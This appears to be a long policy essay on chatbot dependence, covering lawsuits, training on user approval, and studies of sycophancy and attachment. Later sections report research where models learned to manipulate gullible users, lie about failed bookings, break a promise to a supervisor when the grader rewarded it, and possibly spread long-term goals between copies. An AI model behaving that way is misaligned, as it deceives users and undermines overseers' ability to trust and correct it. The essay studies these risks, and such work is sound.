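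In the best-known case against Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The ruling did not decide whether the design had caused the death, and no jury did either, because Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google in January 2026.

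Social media companies have faced similar claims for longer. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to its platforms and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. A settlement isn't a finding of fault either, but this one shows that claims about addictive design can cost a company enough to make it change its products.

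### Competition, open weights and imperfect signals

If one company stops rewarding return visits, its users may drift to a rival that still does. This is a reason to impose the duty by law on all companies at once, and companies under pressure seem to agree. Soon after its settlement, Meta urged competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI answered the states' suits by asking for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry". Both companies have an obvious interest in binding their rivals, but that interest could help spread a better standard.

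Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder problem. One company may train such a model, a second may retrain it on hearts, and a third may sell it as a companion. A court could hold the second company responsible for choosing hearts as the training signal, if it can find that company and the company can pay damages. If the lonely man runs the model on his own computer, no one operates a service that a regulator could correct.

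A corrected signal can also go on rewarding reliance. Suppose a developer drops return visits and asks users a month later how much the chatbot has helped them. People who have grown attached to it may answer more generously:

*rating = usefulness + c × reliance*

The number *c* measures how much attachment affects the survey answer. In the earlier example, the warm reply had a usefulness of 0.5 and led to a reliance of 0.6, while the plain reply had 0.7 and 0.2. The warm reply wins if *c* is above 0.5. With return visits as the signal, the weights were 0.3 and 0.4, so *c* was 0.75 and the warm reply won. If the survey lowers *c* to 0.25, the plain reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

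That is a real improvement, but between two equally useful replies, training would still favor the one that makes the man more reliant. People who left because the chatbot was bad for them may also ignore the survey, which would make the ratings look better than they should.

### What a power penalty would still add

A small penalty could remove the remaining reward for reliance. If *c* is 0.25, subtracting 0.25 points per unit of reliance would leave only usefulness rewarded. The developer would have to measure reliance after all, but measurement errors would matter less than if the penalty had to offset the whole incentive.

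Correcting the signal would also do little about a planning chatbot whose motives came from another part of its training, such as long coding tasks. If the developer could see the man's attachment during training, a penalty that counted it would discourage such a chatbot from cultivating him. A lawsuit could come only after the harm. In an open-weight model, the effects of the penalty would remain when others downloaded the model, at least until someone retrained it.

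Liability also fails to cover dependence that causes no harm. A court compares a user's condition with what it would have been without the product. If the housebound man is no worse off than if he had never signed up, he has nothing to sue for, however much he would do to keep the model. If thousands of contented users would do as much to keep it, the model could have considerable power without giving any of them a legal claim.

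## How much dependence chatbots produce, and in whom

All three views assume that chatbots make enough people dependent to justify action. The evidence is uneven, partly because researchers use "dependence" for different things. The lonely man might enjoy a conversation, intend to come back tomorrow, grieve if the chatbot disappeared, or gradually lose the ability to make friends. Only the grief and the lost ability can be signs of dependence as defined earlier. Researchers have measured enjoyment and intention to return fairly well, attachment less well, and loss of ability hardly at all.

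### Flattery and the intention to return

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a chatbot's habits can make people want to come back. In the first test, 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often on average than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

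Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with either a flattering chatbot or a critical one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

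People also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more, and gave 13% higher ratings when asked how likely they were to return with similar questions. That last figure is the "dependence" in the paper's title. But people gave those ratings after a single conversation, and someone can plan to use a chatbot again without depending on it.

The comparison may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was a reply that disapproved of the participant. Some of the 13% could come from people avoiding a chatbot that had just criticized them. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

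One of the experiments varied the tone of the reply as well as its content. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to whether participants intended to return, but taking their side did. This is weak evidence against the idea that a line like "I'm always glad when you come back" draws people in by its warmth, since the experiment tested only one reply. The effects of flattery on trust and intended return did not depend significantly on any personal trait the researchers measured, so they are not confined to an obviously vulnerable group.

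### Approval of replies that take over a user's judgment

Real users' ratings show the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for those that could disempower the user by distorting beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

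The pattern partly reversed when users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. If they had adopted a value judgment or taken an action that wasn't really their own, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell below average. If they had come to believe something false, the share stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it. The reversal is less informative than it looks because the researchers often identified the first two kinds of case by expressions of regret, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

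These ratings are also only indirect evidence about dependence. The comparison concerns distorted judgment rather than reliance itself, although the two tended to occur together. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply.

A developer that trained directly on such ratings would probably encourage these replies. But developers often train on the scores of a preference model, a type of reward model that learns from people's comparisons between replies, so Sharma and colleagues tested one too. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out replies that take over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N makes the selection stricter, so any bias in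 the preference model should show up more clearly.

With a standard preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, stricter selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it also means that ordinary training would not remove such replies. The classifier that judged the replies was noisy and sometimes treated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". The researchers therefore caution that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one.

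Dependence comes partly from users, who often hand over their judgment without any prompting. In conversations where Claude took over value judgments, users nearly always asked it to, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely pushed back. Those who asked for scripts and instructions mostly accepted them as written. Conversations about false beliefs tended to escalate, as users built more elaborate claims on each confirmation from Claude. Conversations about value judgments or scripts and instructions usually stayed at the same level, as people came back for one decision after another.

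Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, even though its models have become less sycophantic with each generation. This matters most for the third view, because if some people would defer to any chatbot that let them, correcting the training signal would prevent only part of the dependence. But training can also change whether a chatbot lets them defer, since a chatbot can answer "am I wrong?" by asking what the user thinks.

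### A month with a warmer chatbot

One conversation cannot show attachment growing. The experiment that comes closest to the lonely man's situation followed people for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using a steering vector, which is a list of numbers applied to the model's internal activity as it processes text. Adding the vector made the model more "relationship-seeking", meaning that it expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers could set the vector's strength precisely, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and users could not easily change the model's manner through conversation.

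The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults. Each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half debated government policy. The researchers varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session. The table shows the average difference between the warm and cold versions in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

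| What participants rated | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

"Reliance" here means that a user wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acted on its advice, or used its information. This is closer to using a tool than to losing the ability to manage without it.

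Over the month, participants' liking for the warm chatbots fell while their attachment grew. In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at the end of each week rose for everyone, and slightly faster for those with a warm chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction, where people can keep wanting something they like less and less.

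Most effects peaked at a dose of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same behavior, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. Commercial chatbots were already fairly close to the level that creates the most attachment, and their scores were rising.

After a month, a single session with a warm chatbot had made no detectable difference to whether people intended to seek AI companionship, but four weeks of sessions had. This may explain why Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone had no effect on intentions to return. Discussing personal topics instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of warmth. Memory of past conversations made little difference.

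Self-reports can be unreliable, so the researchers added a behavioral test. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% of participants did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, although the researchers had not assigned people to the long and short studies at random. Participants with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those with cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The behavioral evidence for an effect of warmth is therefore weaker than the evidence from the questionnaires.

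Over the month, 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as signals of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 given a warm chatbot that discusses personal matters instead of a cold one that debates policy.

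The classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, so a slight increase in sadness is enough, and the result doesn't show that 23% of users became dependent. Most of the average increase came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access. Some of them may simply have been sorry that the study, which 93% said they enjoyed, was ending.

The trial also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being, which bear on whether using the chatbot left people worse off. Warmth had no discernible effect on any of these. People who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations), but no worse than people who had used the chatbot only once. So on average there is no sign of harm after four weeks. However, the researchers took these measurements as the trial ended, not after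 participants had spent time without the chatbot.

Several features of the trial limit how far its results apply to ordinary use. The researchers paid participants to return every weekday, so the trial doesn't show who would have come back by choice. It also used Llama 3.1, which is much less capable than the best models of late 2026. And the steering vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. In a separate test over a slightly wider range of settings, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest to 89% at the warmest, so some of the attachment may be a response to flattery.

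### Grief after an update

Attachment is easier to see when a company changes the product. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of two such changes by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. The companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and OpenAI later switched to GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update.

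The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT, though some of this could be ordinary annoyance at a worse product. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss and 15% of the ChatGPT ones also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

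These words come from forum posts rather than diagnoses, and people who post on a forum about a chatbot are probably more devoted to it than most users. De Freitas acknowledges that he can't tell how much of the reaction comes from the design of the apps and how much from the users, who may have fewer friends offline. He expects that average users would react too, but less strongly.

De Freitas also thinks attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself, because a sense of security can make people more resilient. According to Harvard D3, he argues that users of AI companions show all four signs psychologists use to recognize attachment between people: they try to stay close, feel distress at separation, seek comfort under stress, and draw enough security from the relationship to go out and do other things. The last sign is almost the opposite of losing an ability, since a man who feels secure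 because he can talk to a chatbot in the evening might find it easier to join a club.

Users' grief at losing a chatbot matters for a power penalty whether or not the attachment was good for them. The grief is direct evidence that losing the chatbot hurts users, which gives them a reason to resist its withdrawal, as the campaign to keep GPT-4o showed. It doesn't show that they were worse off than if they had never started using the chatbot.

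### How common reliance is

Sharma and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often reliance shows up in everyday use. In 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, they found severe reliance, where the user seems unable to function without the AI, in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200. In the most extreme cases, users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first?"

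The severe category is narrower than dependence as defined earlier. The moderate category, which covers people who have difficulty functioning without the AI and are distressed when it is unavailable, fits that definition too. Together they include 3,850 conversations, or about 1 in 400.

The share of conversations that show dependence can differ from the share of users who are dependent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary user has two conversations a day and a dependent user has 20. If half of the dependent user's conversations show dependence, a rate of 1 in 400 conversations means that roughly 1 user in 2,000 is dependent. If only 1 in 20 of them shows it, because the rest are about recipes and spreadsheets, roughly 1 user in 200 is dependent. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so their data cannot narrow this range.

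Both figures are far below the 200 in every 1,000 users assumed in the earlier example of a penalty, but even a small rate affects many people when a service is large. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and at the same rates between 400,000 and 4 million of them would be dependent. This only indicates the scale, since Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between chatbots, which attract different users.

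The estimate has other weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. An initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, signs of risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the people using them, or a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot caused the increase.

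Reliance is concentrated in a minority of users. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest signs (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). An average across all users would therefore be a poor measure of reliance among the people a penalty is meant to protect.

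The same team ran a 28-day randomized trial, focused on ChatGPT's voice mode, in which nearly 1,000 people used the chatbot under different conditions. The effects on well-being were mixed and varied with how people felt at the start and how long they spent with the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the main paper on the trial, treats loneliness, socializing with people, emotional dependence and problematic use as separate outcomes. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on AI companions, reports that in a trial of this kind, heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with greater reliance and loneliness, while other patterns of use brought short-term relief.

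That association does not show that heavy use causes dependence. A trial can randomly assign participants to a voice or a topic, but participants decide how long to talk, and those who are already lonely may talk longer. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

The circumstances of people who rely on chatbots also vary. Among the conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter involved users whose other sources of support had collapsed. Most involved users who had some support with gaps in it, and a few involved users who had plenty. Using a chatbot for company is common and mostly unremarkable. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of participants before the trial, a third said they had turned to AI for company or comfort in the previous year, but only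 4% did so every day. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have done so.

### Doubts about "AI addiction"

Some psychologists think the evidence does not yet justify talk of addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, notes that there is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. Researchers have instead borrowed criteria for addiction to gambling, gaming and social media, such as constant preoccupation, a need for increasing amounts, and discomfort on stopping.

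Borrowed criteria can misclassify ordinary, useful habits as symptoms. A programmer who uses an AI all day, uses it more every month and is irritated when it goes down would meet a crude version of all three. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales built this way may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. Other scales measure a strong emotional bond but include no indicators of dependence. Hours of use are no better a guide to dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance, or a central way of coping with distress.

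The research is also weak overall. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) graded the evidence from 22 empirical studies of engagement with conversational AI and dependence on it, rating sixteen "weaker" and six "moderate". Yan selected and appraised the studies alone, so the grades are one person's judgment.

Some people, however, do describe themselves as addicted. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, found three patterns in such accounts: escaping into role-play, treating the chatbot as a friend or partner, and asking it endless questions. The third pattern shows that a person can be unable to stop without being attached to anyone. According to UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the team examined 334 Reddit posts, in which people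 described intrusive thoughts about the chatbot, distress when they tried to quit, and harm to their work or studies. Since the researchers chose posts by people who already thought they might be addicted, the study shows that such experiences exist but not how common they are.

The sceptics' case against diagnosing addiction is strong, but a power penalty doesn't require a diagnosis. It depends on what people would do to keep a system, and people can do a great deal to keep something without being addicted to it. The doubts about measurement are more damaging. If existing scales can't distinguish a contented programmer from a man who can't get through the day without a chatbot, a penalty based on them would apply to both.

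### From training signal to dependence

No single study has tested every step from a training signal to a dependent user. The argument that training on approval creates dependence combines results from studies that tested separate steps, on different models and with different people.

The early parts are well supported. Meta's experiment with heart reactions showed that training on approval changes a chatbot's style, and randomized experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that flattery increases trust and the intention to return. Kirk and colleagues, who also assigned participants at random, showed that four weeks with a warmer chatbot increases attachment by several points on a 100-point scale. But they added the warmth themselves, so it is an inference that training on users' reactions would produce the same kind of warmth in a similar amount.

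Their results make the inference plausible, because people preferred the warm versions most strongly in the first session, and developers commonly train on reactions to brief exchanges. Training on ratings from later sessions would weaken this incentive, but even in the twentieth session participants found the warm versions 4 points more engaging, so a developer would still favor the versions that left people sadder at parting.

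The later parts are mostly guesswork. It is unclear how often an intention to return becomes a habit, or how often attachment grows until a person cannot readily do without the chatbot. Some Claude users say they have reached that point, but their conversations don't show whether Claude made them dependent or they already were. It is also unclear whether people lose abilities, because none of these studies tested what they could do for themselves before they started using a chatbot and again after they stopped.

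## Whether training for approval stays free of planning

The second view exempts a chatbot that out of habit makes people dependent on it. If such habits tend to turn into plans as training goes on, the exemption will stop applying, and the first two views will penalize much the same systems.

Planning can become more common in two ways, which correspond to two terms in the full formula for how traits change. The version given earlier covers traits that anyone can read off the text. For traits inside the model, Soubki and colleagues add a second term:

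*change in the trait's average level = covariance(growth factor, trait score) + average(growth factor × change in the same reply's trait score)*

The first term is selection, in which replies that come from planning gain probability at the expense of others. The second is transmission, in which the reply stays the same but a different process produces it. For example, a model could write "I'm always glad when you come back" out of habit before a training step and as part of a plan after it. Soubki and colleagues find transmission hard to interpret because an update may also change how a model represents the trait. In their experiment on internal traits, they froze part of the model so that the transmission term would be zero.

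In the earlier toy example, the odds of one style of reply grew by a factor of 1.2 each round. If 1% of replies came from planning and planning had the same advantage, its share would reach about 28% after 20 rounds. But planning has an advantage only where it leads to better-scoring replies than habit does. If a habitual chatbot and a planning one write the lonely man the same sentence, they get the same score, and training doesn't favor planning. Planning is therefore most likely to spread where simple habits do badly, for instance because users differ, tasks vary, or rewards come late.

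### Learning whom to manipulate

Flattering everyone will annoy some users, so a chatbot can score higher by learning whom to flatter. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval would teach a model to do this.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated each reply as those users would. In one setting, a user told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, a user asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The other two settings involved political questions and advice on whether to try something risky.

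The team trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single replies, without anyone comparing two replies. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, the researchers collected the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and training made replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

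At first, every simulated user rewarded such behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group that approved of harmful encouragement and a larger group that did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

An invented example shows why training would favor this. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of responsible advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while among gameable users the figures are 20% and 90%.

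| What the model does | Average approval with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Advises everyone responsibly | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 80.2% |

Targeting raises average approval by only 1.4 percentage points. To a developer watching the average, that would look like an ordinary improvement.

The background information for gameable users described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot therapist, so dependence was one of the cues the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged without the statement that these users were gullible. They did not measure whether the replies made anyone more dependent.

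The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the data. This reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from traveling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful training, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

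These results are about two years old, and the models were weak even then. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, but none of the experiments involved real users. The study shows that training for approval can reward targeting and that some obvious remedies can fail, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

### Skill at winning approval, or a plan for influence?

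Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained models a private scratchpad to write in before it replied, to see how it explained its choices. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often it was openly willing to manipulate people, supposedly for their own benefit, and sometimes it misread a user's description in a way that supported its conclusion. The researchers had not used a scratchpad in training, so they had never directly rewarded this reasoning. They call it "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

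A rule such as "encourage people who seem likely to welcome it" would explain these results without any plan for future influence. The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so training never rewarded the model for anything the user did later. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and the model did not become significantly more harmful than with one or two steps.

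The model's behavior in the advice setting looks more like planning. A simulated user asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and then decided whether to do it. Users who went ahead had a good experience, so they tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the second view's terms, the training signal created an incentive to control what the user did. But the model may only have learned that replies without drawbacks score well, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

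Targeting does involve a skill that a planner would need, though. To cultivate allies, a chatbot would have to recognize who is easily led, and training on approval can teach a model to do that before it has any aim that allies would serve. If the model later acquired a longer-term aim, perhaps from another part of its training, it would already have this skill.

### Learning to seek the score

A model trained on many kinds of task could also learn a single general strategy, which is to work out what the grader wants and provide it. *Physics of RL*, the essay mentioned earlier, uses a toy model to predict when this strategy will win. If *p* is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, then

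*expected reward = p × (reward when it reasons about reward) + (1 − p) × (reward when it relies on habit)*

A habit learned on one task may be useless on the next, but asking "what would score well here?" can help on both. If this reasoning transfers better than habits do, *p* is more likely to rise as training becomes more varied. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to become dominant. When training covers only one kind of task, habits can displace it completely.

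This suggests that a chatbot trained only on hearts would continue to act from habit rather than plan. But developers commonly train the same model on programming, mathematics and other work, where it could develop a tendency to reason about reward and carry it over into conversations with the lonely man.

Such arguments have so far been mostly qualitative. Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that Apollo Research published in December 2026 with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, could help test them. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it against several training setups and models. But to apply it to planning, a developer would first need a reliable way to recognize which replies involved planning.

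*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a commercial developer's training can produce reward-seeking. The evidence comes from versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, which aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to please its users behave alike as long as both want the same thing. The researchers therefore made the two disagree. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that described a grader who preferred one style of code and users who preferred the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. They put these beliefs into training instead of the prompt because a capable model may take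 a claim in its prompt for a test. They then compared the two copies:

*grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the other party prefers it*

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers measured it for neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and found that it tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was instead between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, so training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

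They also tested the model on a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, using figures from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
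|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. In one example, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would want the task completed, and broke its promise without telling anyone.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a December 2026 attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The attempt found no such effect. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could also mean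 that the documents needed more work.

It is also unclear how much this reveals about conversation. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might rely on simple habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat and still reason about graders on programming tasks. A model that seeks reward when programming could therefore still be acting out of habit when it talks with the lonely man.

Even a chatbot that sought reward in its conversations with the man would not necessarily want influence over him. The researchers distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding changes to itself or gaining influence later. Only the second kind would cultivate the man as an ally. Their measure does not separate the two, because both kinds do what they think the grader rewards.

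### How short-term aims might grow after release

A system whose only motive at deployment is to get a high score might later develop other motives. Redwood Research expects such score-seeking to be unstable and describes how a longer-term aim could arise in one running copy of a model and then spread to others.

The aim might appear by chance, or because someone gives the model an unusually ambitious task. Concealment could also produce it. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a booking went through, it may have to explain the missing confirmation the next day, and each new lie makes discovery more damaging. A reward-seeking model could also detect that nobody is scoring it any longer. It might then act as if it were still in training, act on other drives, or start to reconsider its goals, with unpredictable results.

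Long-term goals would then spread more easily than short-term ones. A copy with a long-term goal could use help from other copies, while one that pursues only its current score has little reason to recruit them. It might pass the long-term goal on through shared memory files, workplace chat channels or further training. Because the goal has to arise only once to spread, testing a model before release may not be enough, and Redwood Research recommends checking its motives throughout its use.

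Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative and is mainly worried about AI systems that do research inside AI companies. Those systems may share files and work on the same projects. If a consumer chatbot keeps a separate memory for each user, an aim that arises in one user's conversations cannot spread directly to another's. Redwood's example of a trait that has already spread is also only loosely related, because it involves the character a chatbot played rather than a long-term goal. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

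The argument suggests an experiment. Safety researchers often test their defenses by assuming that a hostile model controls all of its actions. Redwood Research proposes giving the hostile side control of only a small share of the actions and seeing whether it can spread its goal to the rest.

### Selection that rewards patience

A developer's own testing could favor patient behavior even if no chatbot plans ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Such a shift happens when a system changes its own future inputs, as when a recommender changes what its users like. They trained learners to maximize only immediate reward, then added an outer process that compared learners and copied the more successful ones. In simple test environments, this sometimes produced learners that gave up immediate reward for more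 reward later.

A made-up A/B test shows how this can happen. An impatient chatbot gets 10 points of approval from each user every day. A patient one uses part of each conversation to build attachment, which lowers its approval by 1 point that day but raises it by 3 points the next.

| Length of the test | Impatient chatbot | Patient chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 9 |
| 2 days | 20 | 21 |
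| 7 days | 70 | 81 |

Training on each day's approval would favor the impatient chatbot, but a developer who compared the two for a week would ship the patient one. The patient chatbot need not predict that attachment will improve its results later, because the developer's test measures results over the whole week.

As noted earlier, a habit can spread because versions with it win their tests. Here the habit also lowers immediate approval, so the inner loop trains against it even though the outer loop selects for it. The result looks like an investment in future influence, which the second view would penalize, but the chatbot is not aiming for that influence.

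Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between environments so that they don't benefit from the changes they cause. In the example, the developer would randomly reassign users to one of the two chatbots every morning. From the second day on, half of each chatbot's users would have spent the previous day with the patient one, so both would gain 1.5 points on average. The impatient chatbot would then earn 11.5 points a day and the patient one 10.5, so the reward for patience would disappear. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, context swapping made learners behave as short-sightedly as intended.

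The drawback is that the developer can no longer see a chatbot's delayed effects, good or bad. A version that gave better advice would look no better if the advice took a week to help. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI has promised, would take delayed effects into account, but any test that rewards lasting benefits can also reward lasting attachment.

This pressure is probably weak in practice. A choice between two versions carries at most one bit of information, so 15 such choices, roughly as many as Meta made in the *CharacterFlywheel* project, carry at most 15 bits. That is enough to favor a simple habit that some versions already have, but far too little to create an ability to plan where none existed. The versions also differ in many other ways, and the inner loop makes thousands of adjustments between tests. But if one version had already learned, for other reasons,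 to plan, a single test could be enough to get that version released.

### Users who keep a model or persona going

Users can do some of the selecting themselves. If people object when a developer withdraws a model they are attached to, models that inspire attachment may stay in service longer. The campaign to keep GPT-4o is the best-known possible example. If it is one, users' attachment kept the model available for about half a year longer, until OpenAI moved to retire it in early 2026. The model would not have had to plan anything for this to happen.

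The campaign only partly supports that reading, since attachment was only one of the motives Lai found among the protesters. People also campaign to save discontinued soft drinks. OpenAI may have cared more about losing subscribers than about the protest itself, although attachment could be a reason for canceling.

Keeping a model available longer is also not enough for selection to shape future models. For the trait that made people attached to GPT-4o to spread and outlast it, later models would have to inherit it, for example because the developer made them warmer in response to complaints or trained them on conversations with GPT-4o. Otherwise, the protest would only have delayed one model's retirement. Inheritance is not automatic, since many users found the new default model, GPT-5, colder than GPT-4o.

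Personas could spread more easily than models, because copying a persona takes only text. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez's essay about people who campaigned for AI personas on Reddit, describes users who posted "seeds", which are prompts that other people can paste into a chatbot to call up a similar character. Some users also published writing in the hope that developers would train future models on it. If a persona that urges its user to post seeds gets copied more often than one that doesn't, such personas will become more common, whether or not any of them understands why.

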